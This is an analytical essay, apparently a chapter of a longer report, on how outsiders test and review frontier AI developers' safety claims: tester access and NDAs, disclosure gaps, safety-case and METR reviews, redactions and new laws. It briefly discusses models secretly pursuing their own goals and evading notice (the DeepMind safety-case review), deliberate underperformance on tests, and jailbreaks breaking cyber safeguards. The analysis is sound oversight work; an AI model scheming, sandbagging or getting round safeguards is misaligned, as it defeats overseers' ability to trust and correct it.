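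How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones in ability. In July 2026, SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* put the lag at around four months and concluded that even the strongest safeguards on closed models "offer little practical security" if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. If that lag holds for hacking, an open-weight model with Astra's abilities could appear around January 2027, four months after Astra's release. It may take longer, because the four-month estimate is for general ability.

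SecureBio's conclusion is right about information that open-weight models already have, but overstated for the newest abilities. BioTIER doesn't check whether answers are correct, so DeepSeek-V3.1's willingness to answer 95% of the dangerous prompts doesn't show that it would help an attacker as much as a leading model would. During those four months, only models with safeguards offer the best help. Software makers can use that time to find and patch flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. The extra time is much less useful in biology, where defenses take longer.

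Filtering the training data is the main safeguard that still works after a developer publishes the weights. But developers have to filter it before training, when they don't yet know how dangerous the model will be.

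## Who checks what the model cards claim?

Much of the evidence on how well safeguards work, and most of the evidence on capability, comes from the companies that sell the models. A developer sets the threshold, runs the tests, judges the results and publishes them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the safety policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally learn of the decision afterwards, and have to approve it only when the company's case relies heavily on comparisons with rivals' models.

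A company that finds its model has crossed a threshold may have to delay the release or pay for stronger safeguards, so it has a financial reason to reach the opposite conclusion. Even honest staff who want to release a model may stop looking for problems a little early or treat a borderline result as below the threshold. Companies don't always give in to this incentive, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both treated models as dangerous without proof that they were. But someone who reads only the model card can't easily tell whether the incentive affected the company's judgment.

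### What outside testers get to see

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of outside help. Some groups run their own tests on a model before release, others review OpenAI's methods, and individual specialists try the model on tasks from their field and rate how useful it was.

By default, OpenAI gives testers a version of the model intended for the public. For GPT-5, groups working on biology and cybersecurity also got versions with fewer safeguards, so they could measure the model's capabilities as well as its refusals. Several other groups could read the model's written reasoning, which might reveal deliberate underperformance.

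Reviewing a test's methods makes sense when the test is too expensive for outsiders to repeat. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it trained versions of them to be as dangerous as it could make them, to estimate what an attacker might achieve with the weights. Outside reviewers spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results, and OpenAI changed the training process in response. It also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, so readers can judge what effect the review had.

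Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which can make their tests less rigorous. A group given one week with a version that refuses dangerous questions may find no dangerous capabilities, and the developer can still write that outsiders tested the model.

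The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) notes that few organizations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that without common technical standards they design their studies differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI do not routinely draw on a company's private information, whereas independent auditors in more established industries do. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks designed to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditors.

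Government institutes have some advantages over private testers. UK AISI has tested leading models since November 2023 and doesn't depend on developers' fees to survive. OpenAI also works with CAISI, the US counterpart to UK AISI. But a government institute can test a model before release only if it has access to it. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reports that Google had given the UK institute earlier generations of Gemini, but didn't answer when Fortune asked whether the UK or US government had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro.

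Google's November 2025 safety report drew a complaint on Zvi's blog that the outside testers were anonymous. The complaint makes the good practical point that named testers can at least confirm the basic facts as soon as the model comes out, even if their full reports take longer. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) listed the private testers Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside experts who had tested its models, including Gemini 3.

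### Who controls what testers publish

OpenAI's testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviews and approves what they publish. It says it does this to protect confidential information and check for factual errors. The contract excerpts OpenAI has released define confidential information to include everything an unreleased model produces and any work based on that output. A tester who found a serious problem before release therefore couldn't warn the public without OpenAI's written permission.

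OpenAI has approved several detailed reports, including METR's and Irregular's on GPT-5, and it disclosed in its GPT-5.6 card that the UK institute had broken the cyber safeguards in every round. This is evidence that OpenAI doesn't simply suppress bad news, but outsiders can't see which reports it turned down. If ten groups tested a model and two found something alarming, a company could withhold permission from those two, and the public would see only the eight reassuring reports. A list of everyone who tested the model and whether they had asked to publish would mostly solve this without revealing any results.

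Paying assessors creates a weaker version of the same problem. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and never makes payment depend on the findings. A tester may still want to be hired for the next model. For reviews of its risk reports, Anthropic plans to avoid organizations whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on companies like itself. The plan is sensible, although it excludes some of the field's few specialists.

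### What the published documents reveal

Anyone can check a model card for gaps without the developer's permission. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had disclosed by late 2025 about their tests for dangerous abilities.

| Developer and model | Chemical and biological tests | Cyber tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Named tests, with methods; biology only | Named tests, with methods |
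| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Named tests, with methods; mainly biology | Named tests, with methods |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Named tests, with methods; also nuclear and radiological | Named tests, with methods |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Mentioned, without scope or methods | Scope and general approach |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Named benchmarks, no threshold | Named benchmarks, no threshold |
| DeepSeek R1, Z.ai GLM-4.6, Alibaba Qwen3-Max | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

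The institute found that neither Anthropic nor outside testers had evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5 for chemical risks, although Anthropic's thresholds cover chemical as well as biological weapons. Someone reading only that card could easily miss this, because several pages of biology tests make the assessment look thorough. But a comparison like this measures how much companies disclose, so a company that ran poor tests and described them fully would do better than one that ran good tests and didn't report them.

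*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) examines whether an outsider could follow the reasoning from test results to release decisions in eight documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Samadi found the reasoning easier to follow in Meta's report on its Muse Spark model, which describes the risk before safeguards, then the safeguards, then the remaining risk. It was harder to follow in documents that give a polished conclusion without the decision rule, the test conditions or the exact model version. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-4o gives each danger a one-word rating, which readers may remember long after they have forgotten how strong the test was.

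Samadi also warns that a long document can make readers confident before they understand its limits. This seems right, and it complicates the usual demand for more disclosure. However, his evidence is one person's reading of eight documents, not a measurement, and he couldn't check whether any of the conclusions were true.

#### Testing the argument itself

A safety case gives reviewers more to check, because the developer has to write out each step of its argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. That danger differs from weapons or hacking, but Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety case for a model that reaches a CBRN or cyber Critical Capability Level.

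Google DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm in this way only if it understood its own situation and was as good as the best humans at avoiding notice. Tests showed that the model did not have both abilities, so the company concluded that it was safe in this respect.

The reviewers disputed the first step, that a model would need exceptional stealth to do serious damage. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes. Neither incident involved stealth. If an ordinary mistake by someone with the right access can do this much damage, a model might not need exceptional stealth either, and its low score on stealth tests would be much less reassuring.

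This objection concerns the argument and would stand even if every test result were correct, so more testing would not have revealed it. A similar weakness in a weapons assessment might be the assumption that attackers need help with every stage, when some can already do most stages themselves.

The review took six people about a day a week for three months. Their only contact with Google DeepMind was a clarification at the start and a chance for the company to comment on a draft. They couldn't find out whether the safety case had influenced the decision to release the model or covered the tools connected to it. They also had to define severe harm themselves. Barrett and colleagues still praise the company for publishing the safety case, since they could not have reviewed it otherwise.

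Google took less than three months to replace Gemini 3.6 Flash with 3.7 and then 3.8. A review that takes three months can improve the next safety case but will usually come too late for the model it covers.

### Reviews with access to private material

METR (2026) had more information when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's first risk report, from February 2026, on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research and development. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from this was very low, but METR found that the report didn't adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about use of the model inside the company. METR criticized the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

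METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. An accurate conclusion in a safety document therefore doesn't show that the company had good grounds for it at the time, and a company with the same habits might be wrong about the next model.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) used unpublished material from Anthropic and what METR had learned from an earlier review. For the earlier review, Anthropic shared five passages missing from the public version and a draft of its own internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR expected Anthropic to revise the February report after the newer review, so this kind of check can change what a company publishes.

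Weapons findings have had less of this scrutiny. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which outsiders wrote from public evidence, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably hasn't crossed the novel-weapons threshold. But the reviewers call it "highly concerning" that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risk. Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to assess other dangers. The reviewers also suspect that one test, which involved designing RNA sequences, understated the model's ability. They estimate that human participants had two to ten times the resources of the model, which was allowed a million tokens, at a cost of about $50.

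Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a model can automate AI research to a very high degree and the company has removed important information from the public report. GovAI calls the first condition "a very high bar". Crossing the novel-weapons threshold would not trigger the requirement by itself, although outside judgment would be especially useful there because Anthropic's finding depends on a few experts' opinions.

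When Anthropic does commission a full review, it gives reviewers better terms than OpenAI gives testers. Reviewers see a nearly complete report, have 30 days to comment, and may publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. They also say whether the redactions are reasonable. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review and to approve the choice of reviewers. The trust had not requested one by the time of the August risk report, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

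Google DeepMind commits to less. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the company's new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment "with limited external accountability".

### Disputes over what companies disclose

#### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing card

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the dispute was partly about what counts as a release. In July 2023, Google had promised the White House that it would publish a safety report for every major public model more powerful than the existing best. In April 2025, Google's head of product for Gemini said the company considered this release "experimental", according to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development. But Google was advertising the model as its most capable yet, and anyone could use it, so the label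 did not reduce the help an attacker could get from it.

The card came out on April 16, about three weeks after the model, and didn't mention outside testing. Google added a reference to "third party external testers" on April 28 without naming them. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Nolan and Kahn companies that can't keep their own promises are releasing models too quickly. OpenAI had also published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks late.

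Google then said it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family", Fortune reported. Bankston worried that versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity would get no separate results, even though adapting a model can change its behavior considerably. Google has since gone somewhat beyond this plan by publishing longer reports for both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.7, which belong to the same family.

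#### The Gemini 3.7 report

Google DeepMind published the longer report it had promised for Gemini 3.7 Flash and added a link to it in the model card. The versions of the card with and without the link are both dated August 2026, and neither records when the company added it, so the card doesn't show how long the model was public without the full assessment. The company's conclusions in the table are word for word the same in both versions.

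Even a short delay can matter, because customers decide whether to adopt a model in its first weeks, when outsiders might still influence how the company protects it. Adding a dated list of changes to each card would take almost no effort.

#### Anthropic's redactions and the gap nobody had reported

Anthropic's risk report of August 14, 2026 discloses that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rated and conversed with its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the blocking had also switched off the logging, so nobody was reviewing the traffic.

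Anthropic later had a model search all the messages people had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, nearly all of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but says the discovery makes it more likely that other unknown gaps exist. It also raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low".

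The February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk, so a reviewer who checked every sentence of it would probably have missed the gap. Finding it would have required access to the company's systems, which is the best argument for the kind of audit that *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes.

Anthropic also removed one incident completely from the August report. It published a review of the draft by its own model, Claude Mythos 5, which had access to internal messages, documents and code. According to the review, the incident was among the most informative about how the company's models behave, and Anthropic could have published a less specific account. Anthropic called these criticisms fair. A company's own model is a poor substitute for an independent auditor, and the review took only 24 minutes. But the model had seen the removed passage, and its review is the only opinion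 the public has on whether removing it was justified.

### When secrecy is justified

There are good reasons to withhold some of this material. A detailed account could confirm which answers work, reveal how to avoid a classifier, or show an attacker exactly where a model fails and so which step needs a human expert. The international commitments that Google and other companies made in Seoul in 2024 allow this by exempting disclosures that would increase risk. They also exempt commercial information whose sensitivity is out of proportion to the public benefit of disclosing it.

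Anthropic's policy lists four reasons for redaction: public safety, legal duties, privacy and intellectual property. Readers need to know which reason applies to each redaction, because protecting intellectual property may be reasonable for a business but doesn't make anyone safer. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to aim to justify it briefly.

Companies also tend to withhold more than the security argument justifies. An attacker would probably gain little from knowing how many experts took part in a test, how long they had, which version of the model they used, or what score would have counted as crossing the threshold. Those details would greatly help readers judge how much to trust the result. If the evidence is dangerous to publish, a company can show it to a few vetted reviewers and let them publish their judgment. Under the Seoul commitments, companies similarly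 share with their home governments the details they can't make public.

### What the law adds

For most of this period, a company that published late or disclosed little was at worst breaking a promise. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice have since turned some of these promises into duties for the companies they cover. New York has also passed a law for large developers, the RAISE Act.

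METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) illustrates how a company might comply with both the EU code and SB 53, though METR warns that the template may not fully satisfy either.

| What the template commits a company to | Main exception or limit |
|---|---|
| Assess every model for CBRN, cyber, manipulation and loss of human control | The company defines its own risk levels |
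| Do a full assessment before sale, and at least every six months for its most capable models | No six-monthly repeat if nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" |
| Give independent evaluators the most capable versions, including ones with minimal safeguards | Not for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" |
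| Write a detailed report before sale and update it when the risk changes | The public gets a summary |

The first limit preserves much of the original conflict of interest. METR notes that the code doesn't prescribe the risk levels in its template, so developers can choose others and decide how precisely to define them. METR's example for cyber is a model that succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. An outside tester could check whether a model had reached this level, but would find it much harder to check whether a model could cause harm "at severe scale".

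The exception for similar models could matter a great deal. Google DeepMind has already skipped full evaluations of several Flash models because it judged them no more dangerous than an earlier model. If a company can use similar judgment to skip outside testing, evaluators won't see the models it misjudges. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code also calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators without saying what that means.

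Some developers want stronger rules. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require companies to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, use external evaluators, and continually disclose results and incidents. In its safety policy, Anthropic goes further and suggests that third parties should decide whether a developer's argument for safety is good enough. A company can support such rules out of self-interest as well as concern, because they would bind its competitors too.

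### US government intervention

In June 2026, the US government introduced a voluntary scheme through which developers can give it access to leading models before release. Government testers can examine risks that involve classified information, which private groups can't, and they could find a problem while the company still has time to fix it. But companies can decline to take part, and the least careful developers have the most reason to decline.

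Members of Congress have also questioned AI companies directly. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar said Anthropic had failed to fully answer several questions about three security incidents involving its models. The office asked which models and period Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs covered, and whether the company could confirm that there were no other incidents. The question about coverage is important because a count of incidents means little without that information, but a letter can't force a company to reply.

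That same June, the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market from June 12 to July 1. None of the testers, reviewers or comparisons described above has affected a released model so immediately.

The government's power to suspend a model quickly is valuable if the model is really dangerous. But if Anthropic is right that the jailbreak gave users nothing they couldn't get from weaker models, comparing Fable 5 with those models first might have avoided a suspension of nearly three weeks. Access before release would help officials make such comparisons quickly, though it would not have guaranteed that they found the jailbreak, which outside researchers at Amazon discovered. The order may also have made the access scheme less voluntary in practice, since companies now know that the government can take a model off the market within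 days.
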